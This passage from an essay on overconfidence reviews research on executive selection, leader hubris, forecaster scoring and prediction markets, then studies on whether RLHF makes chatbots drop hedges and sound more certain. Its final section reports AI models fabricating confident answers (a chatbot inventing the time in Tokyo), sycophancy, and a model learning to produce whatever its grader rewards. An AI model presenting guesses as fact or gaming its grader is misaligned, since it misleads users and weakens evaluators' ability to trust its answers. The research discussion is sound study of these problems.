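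The share of chief executives who count as overconfident depends on where researchers set the threshold. The option in the example is 100% "in the money" because the gain equals the exercise price. Malmendier and Tate later used a threshold of 67%, and Chicago Booth describes a version that starts at 40%. Li and Tong (2022) studied how companies replace their chief executives in *Who shall succeed?* An earlier version of the paper, *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, required 100% on at least two occasions and classed 35.2% of 4,596 chief executives as overconfident. Li and Tong also cite a measure based on press coverage that put the figure at 74.6%. These numbers are useful for comparing groups of executives, but they don't measure the proportion who are really overconfident.

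An executive might also hold his options for other reasons. He may know that good news is coming, but Malmendier and Tate found that the chief executives who held on did not profit from it, and they would have if they knew more than the market. He may also like risk, which this finding doesn't rule out, because someone who enjoys a gamble will hold on without expecting unusual gains. Or he may be too optimistic about his company while fully aware that he could be wrong. Campbell and colleagues, whose thresholds Li and Tong adopted, call the trait optimism.

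Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option-based measure with detailed personality assessments. Chief executives who held on to their options had several traits associated with overconfidence, but also some associated with lower ability. So the measure seems to capture overconfidence, along with other things. It does not capture overprecision, the error behind Goel and Thakor's tournament.

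### Who moves up from the executive pool

Li and Tong examined 1,063 changes of chief executive between 1992 and 2010, and classed 707 as retirements and 356 as forced. They applied the options measure to the outgoing chief executive, the successor and the company's best-paid senior managers, from whom the successor usually came. They called executives "diffident" if they cashed in their options unusually early and "rational" if they fell between the diffident and the overconfident. The table covers companies whose outgoing chief executive was overconfident.

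| How the overconfident chief executive left | Senior managers who were overconfident | Inside successors who were overconfident | Outside successors who were overconfident |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retired | 49.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Forced out | 43.4% | 39.8% | 18.4% |

These figures imply that after a retirement, an overconfident manager had about a 28% probability of getting the job, compared with 18% for one of his colleagues. After a forced departure, the probabilities were about 20% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Tong conclude that boards tolerate overconfidence while things go well, then correct for it when they fire someone. The evidence of a correction is clearest among successors from outside, but there were only 24 of them in the first row and 38 in the second.

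The share price could explain part of this pattern. Options get deep into the money only when the shares have risen a lot. At a company that has done well, the retiring chief executive and the successor can both hold such options and so may both look overconfident, which is less likely at a company whose shares have fallen. Li and Tong found that the companies that forced out their chief executives had lagged behind their industries in the year before. They also define "forced" loosely, counting any living chief executive who left before the age of 59 and did not stay on the board, which could include someone who left for a better job.

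Comparing successors with their own colleagues is safer because both groups held options on the same shares. However, Li and Tong generally classified successors by their behavior up to their last year as chief executive, which mixes boards' choices with any change in the successors after they took over. This may also have given successors more time than their colleagues to qualify as overconfident. Li and Tong report similar results when they used only the years before promotion.

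Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, measured executives' confidence before promotion. They looked at 1,907 cases in which a company chose a CEO from among its own executives, and controlled for each candidate's tenure, position and pay. Overconfident candidates were more likely to get the job. This is the best evidence that companies select overconfident people, because it compares candidates within a company before any of them became CEO. However, the coming promotion could itself explain the apparent overconfidence, since an heir apparent might hold on to his stock options because he expects to run the company soon or wants to show the board his loyalty.

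### Why boards might choose them

Some boards may want an overconfident leader. Banerjee and colleagues found that slow-growing, low-risk companies were more likely to promote one, perhaps because their boards wanted change. Large, low-risk companies gained value after choosing an overconfident leader, but across all companies the choice made no significant difference to value.

Overconfident executives were also more likely to be promoted where directors sat on many boards or had strong protection against removal, perhaps because these boards were not looking closely. The published version of the paper, *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), suggests that such boards mistake luck for skill when a confident executive's risks pay off. This explanation is close to the mechanism in Goel and Thakor's model, but it is an interpretation of the promotion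 pattern. To establish it, the researchers would need to show that the promoted executives had run riskier projects and had good luck with them.

Companies commonly promote people for their results. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on chief executives' biases, cite a study of 214 sales firms that promoted people largely for their current performance and gave less weight to traits that predict good management. They also cite an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. If leaders prefer people who think as they do, an overconfident chief executive can appoint the overconfident managers from whom the board later picks a successor. Overconfidence could then persist at a company even without a tournament that rewards it.

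Li and Tong found that 45.3% of retiring chief executives in innovative industries were overconfident, compared with 33.7% in other industries. But boards in innovative industries don't seem more inclined to promote overconfident managers. After retirements there, 43.6% of inside successors were overconfident, compared with 33.7% of senior managers. In other industries, the figures were 37.0% and 24.6%, a slightly larger gap. Innovative companies seem to have more overconfident leaders partly because a larger share of their managers are already overconfident, which may reflect where people choose to work.

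Overconfident people made up 41% of the chief executives whose departure Li and Tong classed as forced, significantly more than their 35.2% share of all chief executives. Dismissals therefore undo some of the selection for overconfidence, but only after the person has run the company for a while.

### Looking like a leader

A confident manner may count for more when a selection panel interviews strangers than when a board promotes from within, because the board has years of results to judge by and the panel has much less. In *Playing the trump card* (2019), Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues studied human-resources consultants who were assessing candidates for an advertised leadership position. The more overconfident candidates got better hiring recommendations.

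In another of their studies, participants gave a five-minute job talk to a panel of experts. The stress affected overconfident participants less, which improved their pitches. They did not have to bluff, which fits the evidence that sincere confidence is persuasive. In a third study, the researchers varied a candidate's competence and confidence separately. People saw more leadership potential in confident candidates, whether or not the candidates were competent.

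These results concern recommendations and impressions, and a company might still reject a candidate whom a consultant liked. But they show that professional assessors use the confidence heuristic, as do students choosing between fictional advisors. Ronay and colleagues also ran a computer simulation of elections in which candidates could adjust to voters' preference for confidence. Competent candidates then became less likely to win, presumably because confidence no longer distinguished them from the rest.

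### People who put themselves forward

Overconfident people can also be overrepresented among leaders because they are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are overconfident. If 60% of them apply for a manager's job and only 30% of the others do, the company gets 18 overconfident applicants and 21 others. If it chose among them at random, it would appoint an overconfident person 46% of the time.

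Ben Weidmann and colleagues tested whether people who want to lead are good at it. According to IZA's *Overconfidence undermines leadership effectiveness* (2024), they had 555 people work on numerical, spatial and analytical problems in teams of three. Managers assigned the work, monitored progress and kept up morale. The researchers randomly matched managers with teams so they could separate each manager's contribution from that of the people being managed.

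Managers who had been eager for the job did worse than managers whom the researchers picked by lottery. They also tended to overrate their abilities, especially their social skills. Azure Gilman of Fortune reported that more than half of the eager managers described their performance as better than average, compared with 38% of those picked by lottery. About half of any group can be right to rate themselves above average, but the eager managers did so more often than the lottery group despite performing worse.

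The experiment supports the idea that overconfident people can also become leaders by putting themselves forward, even if no board prefers confident people. But it does not show that companies usually give the job to whoever wants it most, or that overconfidence made these people want it. A person may seek a manager's job for the status and also overrate himself. Companies can also correct for who applies. In the same experiment, choosing managers by their scores on tests of reasoning and economic decision-making produced much better managers than relying on volunteers.

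### What winning the post does to a leader

Competing for a post may also change the winner. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a leader in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*. They divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave them a general knowledge test. In a third of the groups, the student with the highest score became the leader. In another third, the researchers drew lots among the top three, a method the University of Basel introduced in 1718 for appointing professors. In the rest, they drew lots among all six.

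The leader then chose how to pay the group. The options ranged from about $23 for everyone to about $41 for the leader and about $1 for each of the others. Berger and colleagues define hubris as overconfidence combined with abuse of power, so they looked at leaders who had overestimated their own test scores and then chose one of the two most selfish options. The table shows how many leaders made a selfish choice. The last two columns are derived from the paper's regression results.

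| How the leader was chosen | Leaders who overestimated their score | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Among overconfident leaders, drawing lots among the top three cut selfish choices from 39% to 12%. Berger and colleagues suggest that winning outright confirms these leaders' belief that they are exceptional, while being chosen by lot reminds them that they were lucky. But the other leaders became more selfish under the lottery, so a group that switched to it would have been treated about as selfishly as before, and by a leader who knew less. Top scorers had answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, compared with about three and a half more for leaders drawn from the top three.

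The experiment is weaker evidence on whether winning makes people overconfident. In the groups with a straight competition, 28 of the 48 leaders overestimated their scores, compared with 17 of the 48 whom the researchers picked from all six. We would expect this if winning raised the leaders' opinion of themselves. But the researchers asked about scores only after announcing the leader, so they could not see whether anyone's estimate had changed, and the leaders' actual scores also differed between the methods. Berger and colleagues also accept that their design could not test whether competition selects overconfident people, because knowledge alone determined the winner.

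Once in charge, leaders may have trouble discovering that they are overconfident. Guenzel and Malmendier point out that chief executives make many of their big decisions only rarely. The effect of a decision is hard to separate from everything else that happened at the time, and people tend to credit themselves when things go well.

### Traders and early wins

The finance researchers Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean proposed that early wins can make traders overconfident, because traders give themselves too much credit for success. This could keep them from learning their limits sooner than chief executives do, even though they get results far more often.

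Suppose a skilled trader makes money in 60% of years and an unskilled one in 50%, and a newcomer thinks he is equally likely to be either. After five good years and five bad ones, he should put the chance that he is skilled at 45%. If he counts each good year twice, he puts it at 67%. Over ten years, this overestimate is largest with six good years. It shrinks with more, because a trader who keeps winning probably is skilled. After ten good years out of ten, his estimate is 97% when it should be 86%. Unlike the newcomer in Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, this trader starts with an accurate opinion of himself and becomes overconfident by giving his good years too much weight.

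In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen tested whether trading changes confidence in a laboratory market with 112 students. In each of 14 rounds, eight people traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 100 or 300 points. Each had seen two clues about its value, which were more reliable in some versions of the market than in others. Before and after trading, participants predicted how their profits would rank among the eight. Their tendency to rank themselves too high or too low hardly changed in any version of the market, even among people who had taken part before.

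The result is evidence against the idea that markets quickly cure overconfidence. It is much weaker evidence against Gervais and Odean, because participants gave their second prediction after seeing the prices at which they bought and sold, but before learning what the asset was worth and whether they had won. Wang and colleagues also could not measure overprecision after trading, because by then the clues of all eight traders usually pointed so strongly to one value that near certainty was justified.

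Losses could still drive overconfident traders out of the market. In the version of the experiment that Wang and colleagues consider most realistic, nobody knew how good the other traders' clues were. Among experienced participants who read too much into their own clues, each extra point of exaggeration in their valuation of the asset was associated with about 4.3 points less profit. For a trader who was off by 10 points, that would be about 43 points less, out of a typical profit of roughly 500. But when participants knew that half of the group had better clues, this association disappeared. Each estimate comes from only two sessions with experienced traders, and Wang and colleagues cite some studies in which overconfidence reduced profits and others that suggest it raised them.

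Overconfident traders might still reach senior posts despite a reliable penalty if a bank promoted whoever made the most money last year. Taking more risk can make a trader more likely to finish first even if he earns less on average, as in the tournament with ten managers.

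## Can track records and scoring rules remove the reward for overconfidence?

A consultant who says 95% when the evidence supports 70% benefits only if his confidence wins him more clients than his mistakes lose him. Optimists expect that once clients can see how forecasts turned out, they will leave advisors who were often sure and wrong. Sah and colleagues tested this with a task like Radzevick and Moore's, guessing people's weight from photographs.

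### What clients do with results

In the first experiment, 184 people each received advice from one fictional advisor, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident and was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. Participants learned the true weight each time and later rated the advisor's credibility on a five-point scale. Accurate advisors scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were unsure, while inaccurate advisors scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure. Confidence therefore helped accurate advisors and hurt inaccurate ones, as the optimists would expect.

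The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could learn whether the advisor had been right. Some saw the results for free, some never saw them, and others could buy them for one lottery ticket per photograph. Each photograph could earn a participant at most two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved from their own estimates toward the advisor's.

| Access to results | Moved toward confident advisor | Moved toward unsure advisor |
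|---|---:|---:|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For a fee | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows were statistically significant. Participants who could not see results also rated confident advisors as more credible.

When results cost a ticket, participants bought them 22% of the time. Of those with an unsure advisor, 53% bought results at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident advisor. An advisor's confidence therefore discouraged participants from buying the results that could have shown it was unjustified. Participants who never paid moved twice as far toward confident advisors as toward unsure ones (83% versus 42%), while those who paid moved about equally far toward both. But participants chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

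The wrong advisors in these experiments were also unusually easy to spot, since they were wrong five times in a row while claiming to be nearly certain. By contrast, Price and Stone's overconfident stock advisor was right on 18 of 24 stocks, and his stated probabilities were typically 15 points more extreme than his rival's. Students saw the results and still tended to prefer him. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had little reason to pay attention because they had no money at stake, and that the 15-point gap may have been too small to notice. The overconfident advisor also looked like the better forecaster on the 18 stocks he got right.

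### How many forecasts does it take?

Clients will leave an overconfident advisor only if the questions he forecasts have clear outcomes, somebody keeps a record, and the clients look at it. The record also has to be long enough to distinguish exaggeration from bad luck.

Suppose two consultants always make the same call and are right 70% of the time, but one says he is 70% sure and the other says 90%. The second consultant's Brier score is better by 0.08 on each correct call and worse by 0.32 on each wrong one, so he falls behind only if more than a fifth of the calls are wrong.

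| Forecasts | Honest consultant has better score | Tie | Exaggerator has better score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 5 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 20 | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| 50 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

A client with only one consultant could decide to distrust him if at least six of 25 forecasts at 90% turn out wrong. If the consultant says 90% when he should say 70%, this rule would catch him 81% of the time. It would wrongly condemn a true 90% forecaster 3% of the time. Catching a consultant who exaggerates half as much, saying 80% instead of 70%, about as reliably would take roughly 110 forecasts, more than four times as many.

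These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which events come in blocks, and all the events in a block turn out the same way. If a consultant's 25 forecasts came in blocks of five, they would provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. In another example, many events share a probability of either 25% or 75%, and nobody knows which. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, but over a long series she will almost certainly look worse than a rival who happened to pick the correct probability and used it throughout. Similarly, an election in which all the close states swing together can reward a reckless forecaster.

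### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives an advisor a reason to be honest before anyone has a long record to study. Forecasting platforms often score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to gain 28 points by forecasting 80%, gain 21 by forecasting 90%, and lose 34 by forecasting 99%. The higher forecasts earn more if the event happens, but not enough to make up for the larger loss if it doesn't.

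A scoring rule works if the score is all the advisor cares about, but the consultant also wants the shopkeeper's $10 fee. Exaggerating to 95% gained him a dollar in expected fees and lost him 12 cents in accuracy pay, so the accuracy pay would have to be about eight times as large to cancel the gain. An honest consultant would then earn about $12.60 for accuracy on average, more than the fee itself, and the shopkeeper would also owe accuracy pay to the rival he didn't hire. Even the larger accuracy pay would not make the consultant fully honest. A squared penalty barely reduces his pay for the first few points of exaggeration, so if his chance of being hired rises steadily with the number he states, he would still expect to earn the most by stating about 82%.

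A single prize for the top score creates a similar conflict, as in the rain contest, because it rewards finishing first rather than scoring well on average.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues solve this problem by turning scores into chances of winning. Each of n forecasters starts with an equal chance, and the organizer adjusts it according to how well she did compared with the others:

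chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others).

A forecaster's score can be 1 minus her Brier score. The forecasters' chances of winning the prize always add up to one. Each forecaster's chance rises linearly with her own score, so the forecast that maximizes her expected score also maximizes her chance of winning.

In the rain contest, a forecaster raises her chance of winning from a third to 60% by switching her forecast from 60% to 100% while her two rivals stay honest. In the lottery, the same switch lowers her chance to 28% on average (39% if it rains and 12% if it doesn't).

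The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. In a contest with n people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 100 people even a perfect forecaster facing hopeless rivals would win at most 2% of the time. Adding questions doesn't raise this limit, because the simple version averages each person's chances over all the questions. If one of two forecasters has a Brier score 0.04 better than the other's (the gap between the honest consultant and the exaggerator), she wins 52% of the time, however long the contest lasts.

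Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honest reporting remains the best strategy if forecasters also believe that the events are independent. But the forecaster with the 0.04 advantage would need about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of beating her one rival, and roughly a million to have the same chance against 99 equally matched rivals.

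Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, shorten the contest by allowing slightly dishonest forecasts. In one version of their method, a forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with her total score, but slowly enough that no single question affects it much. If the organizer sets the growth rate so that nobody gains by reporting a forecast more than four percentage points from what they believe, the same forecaster needs about 19,000 questions to have a 95% chance of beating 99 rivals. That is far fewer than a million, but still more than most contests could include.

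Lotteries also don't remove the rewards that winners get outside the contest. If a high rank brings enough prestige, Sempere and Lawsen note, forecasters will still exaggerate to reach one. Forecasters can also enter several contests and publicize only their best results. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but that would remove part of the appeal of competing, and organizers might have to pay more.

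### What forecasting platforms do now

Metaculus divides prize money by score instead of holding a lottery. Since March 2024, it has compared each forecaster's logarithmic score on every question with the other forecasters' average and added up the differences. Forecasters with a positive total share the prize money in proportion to the square of that total. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that sharing it in proportion to the totals themselves would have spread the money too thinly. Applied to past tournaments, the new rule gave the best forecaster an average of 21% of the money, compared with 41% under the old rule.

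Metaculus calls the new method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. In short tournaments, squaring the totals still rewards some risk-taking. Suppose a forecaster has 50 points with one question left, and everyone, including her, believes the event has an 80% chance. If she says 80%, she stays at 50 points, which squares to 2,500. If she says 90%, she rises to about 62 points if the event happens, and otherwise falls below zero and wins nothing. Her squared total then averages about 3,050, so exaggerating raises her expected prize by about a fifth. If she had started with 500 points, the same exaggeration would lower it by about 1%.

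Small details can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honest forecasts. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen found such a flaw in Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose parent company uses it to recruit professional "superforecasters". The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so a question that closed early counted as much as one that ran its full length. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance of happening later that year. The forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets her best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks. Metaculus avoids this by giving less weight to questions that close early.

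### Prediction markets

A prediction market pays traders for correcting a wrong probability. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can serve as a forecast. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying at 60 cents and to lose 20 cents by buying at 90. His profit doesn't depend on impressing a client or outranking other traders. Markets that use play money and reward the traders at the top of a leaderboard bring back the incentive to gamble, as Witkowski and colleagues note.

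The broadest recent evidence on calibration comes from a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, who circulated an early version as *The knowability of the future*. It covers about a million resolved questions on the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and on Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. But Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that forecasts were systematically too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

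Pooling many subjects can hide such errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found large differences in calibration between subjects on Kalshi and Polymarket. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades tended to have more underconfident prices, meaning prices too close to 50%. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites research that found especially large bias in weather markets, so frequent questions and quick answers don't guarantee good calibration.

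As Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, a market can be well calibrated without being informative. A better test is whether markets beat other forecasts. According to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets did not beat election forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the 2026 midterm campaign, though they did better near Election Day.

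People often judge the markets on weaker evidence. Kalshi and Polymarket each reported that their favorites won 98% of midterm races, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). If the favorites' average price was 98 cents, the markets were well calibrated, but if it was 90 cents, they were underconfident. A single upset is just as hard to interpret. Both markets gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance on the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and she lost (Grigera Naón, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, 2026). Even if the markets are well calibrated, one in 20 such favorites should lose.

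A market can be well calibrated even if its individual traders aren't, because their errors can cancel out and some can profit from the mistakes of others. A client can consult the market price instead of choosing between confident advisors. But the shopkeeper is unlikely to find a market on whether his local station will open on time.

### Where nobody can keep score

Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather forecasters and sports tipsters, whose past forecasts are easy to check. They contrast these forecasters with management consultants and political candidates, whose predictions are often vague, hedged with conditions and slow to resolve. A consultant whose forecasts take two years to resolve can build a record of 25 forecasts only by pooling many clients, but each client knows mainly about his own case. A client who follows the advice also never learns what would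 have happened otherwise.

Good consultants have a reason to publish their records. In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated confident advisors 4.41 for credibility when they knew the advisors were accurate, and 3.54 when they couldn't check. Clients could take a missing record as a warning, but they would need assurance that a published one included the failures.

In medicine, a doctor may treat enough patients to test their forecasts, but each patient sees only one result. If a surgeon tells 100 patients that each has a 90% chance of a good recovery and 70 of them recover well, the record is long enough to expose the exaggeration, but those 70 have no reason to doubt the surgeon. A hospital could record the stated probabilities and compare them with the outcomes, allowing for how ill the patients were. Forecasts made before a treatment is chosen are harder to score,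 because the treatment can change the outcome.

Television forecasting usually lacks both clear questions and a track record. Project Hindsight's *Metaforecasting* quotes Tetlock and Gardner's complaint that "accuracy is seldom determined after the fact". AI is making track records easier to compile. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, describes a public database that uses AI to find and score tens of thousands of past predictions by commentators. It ranks people by a measure that favors longer records, so 80 correct predictions out of 100 would normally rank above 9 out of 10. Tabarrok, who was in first place, warned that the AI sometimes seemed to count comments on current events as predictions.

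Such a ranking could help producers avoid pundits who are usually wrong. It would not remove the reward for overconfidence, because two pundits who make the same calls get the same rank even if one says 70% and the other 90%. The archive would also have to record how sure each pundit was, and many pundits never give a number.

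## Does training on human approval make AI systems sound more certain?

Instead of hiring a consultant, the shopkeeper could ask an AI chatbot whether the station will open on time. The chatbot isn't competing for a fee, but its developer has probably trained it on people's judgments of its answers. If those people take confident wording as a sign of knowledge, or dislike hedges, the training could make the chatbot sound more certain than its accuracy warrants.

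A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, which produces a base model, and then usually on examples of good answers. They often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

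### How a slight preference can grow

The standard kind of reward model assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the authors analyze what the last step does to such scores. If training works perfectly, the new frequency of each answer is proportional to

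old frequency × e^(β × score),

where β measures how strongly the training favors high scores over staying close to the starting model. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the formula applies to any trait that affects the score.

Suppose the model at first gives the shopkeeper two answers equally often: "The station will open within two years" and "I think the station will open within two years". If 55% of people prefer the plain version, the reward model scores it 0.20 points higher. With a β of 10, training multiplies the odds of the plain version by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives the plain version for other illustrative values.

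| β | 51% of people prefer plain | 55% prefer plain | 60% prefer plain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several drafts and showing the user only the one with the highest score. Even the smallest preference for drafts without hedges then has a large effect. If each of four drafts has an even chance of containing a hedge, the shopkeeper sees a hedge only when all four contain one, which happens one time in 16.

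People also reward accuracy, at least when they can recognize it, but training can still remove most of the hedges. Suppose the starting model hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. If plain wording earns the same 0.20 points in both cases and β is again 10, training leaves hedges on 24% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A hedge is still a useful warning, but about three quarters of the wrong answers now lack one.

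In the formula, RLHF is more like selecting confident advisors than like an advisor responding to a fee. Training makes some of the model's existing answers more common and others rarer, which doesn't require the model to aim to impress anyone.

### What reward models learned about hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of a bias against hedges. They had an open-source reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, worded with 30 phrasings that language models commonly produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. The 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements would mean, under the formula for people's choices, that people choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

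The annotators whose choices went into the training data had a much milder preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, so about 53% of the hedged texts were rejected. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). But in direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

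The competing texts also differed in other ways, so even this mild preference may not have been a dislike of hedging itself. Annotators may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right only 32% of the time, compared with 53% for emphatic ones.

A model can sound certain without using emphatic language. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People said they would rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but would look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Penalizing hedges in training is therefore enough to make a model sound more certain.

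The researchers also compared successive versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The base version and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic expressions, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic expressions than hedges. A strong penalty on hedges could cause this reversal even if training didn't reward emphasis, because with fewer hedges, emphatic expressions make up a larger share of the two.

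The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model from the 2024 study and four that were at or near the top of a public ranking. They used the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so differences in quality could not explain the result. All five reward models gave wrong answers higher scores without the hedge, although hedging makes a wrong answer less misleading. When the researchers added the hedge only to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

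This wording is close to the "I am not sure" that Gaertig and Simmons found people dislike in human advisors. They also found that people did not mind advisors who gave a probability. The test by Fein and colleagues doesn't show how reward models would score a probability statement such as "There is a 70% chance that the station will open on time".

### Confidence scores before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied numerical confidence ratings instead of wording. They tested two language models before and after training on human preferences. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread across the scale before the training and clustered near the top after it.

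To find out why, the researchers attached confidence scores to answers from a standard test set for reward models. They gave one copy of each answer a random score from 7 to 10 and an identical copy a random score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, whether the answer was good or bad.

This experiment isolates the effect of stated confidence, but it doesn't show that human annotators preferred high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no such scores. The reward models must have learned the preference from something else, perhaps from how annotators rated hedged answers or from texts in which a high score means good work.

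Greater confidence would be justified if RLHF raised the models' accuracy by as much. In the researchers' own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

A 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues seems to point the other way. It found that after RLHF, the probabilities models state can be better calibrated than their internal ones (discussed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues of how language models express uncertainty). An internal probability is the weight a model gives to each possible continuation, such as the letters A to D on a multiple-choice test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of these internal probabilities for GPT-4, which were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

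Both findings can be true because they involve different comparisons. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. Before RLHF, its internal probability averages 71% and it states 75%. After RLHF, its internal probability averages 95% and it states 85%. The stated figure is now more accurate than the internal one, as Tian and colleagues found, but less accurate than it was before RLHF, as Leng and colleagues found.

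A model may also contain better information about its accuracy than either number provides. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar examined models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They found a well-calibrated signal of whether the answer was right, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind the model's stated confidence. This resembles the gap between the confidence an advisor holds and the confidence they express. But it doesn't show that the model is bluffing, because the model may not use a signal that researchers can read from its activity when it states a number.

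### Models also learn to guess

AI systems can learn to give overconfident answers even if nobody prefers confidence. Kalai and colleagues point to tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so training it to do well on such tests teaches it to guess. They found this grading in nine of the ten popular tests they examined. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

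One proposal is to state a confidence threshold in each question and penalize mistakes to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose two points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know". Training rewards can be changed in a similar way. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers gave a model full credit for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and it then declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set.

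Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it leaves out the hedge. If the grader checks only the date, "I think it's 30 September" earns the same point as "30 September". Since the hedge doesn't affect the score, even a slight human preference for unhedged answers can train the model to drop it and present a guess as fact.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) blames RLHF for such answers. DeVilling argues that human raters penalize models for admitting uncertainty, so models learn to satisfy users without regard for truth. His example is a chatbot that states the exact time in Tokyo, then admits when challenged that it has no access to a clock. This shows confident fabrication but not its cause, since right-or-wrong grading could produce the same answer. The essay offers no new data on raters' choices or on models before and after RLHF. Kalai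 and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it teaches models to disregard truth.

DeVilling is more persuasive about the limits of calibration. A model that assigns a well-calibrated 70% probability to each of its answers can still state them all as fact, and the user then has no way to know that about three in ten are wrong.

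### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, training has only made some kinds of answer more common. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. That would be closer to how incentives affect human advisors.

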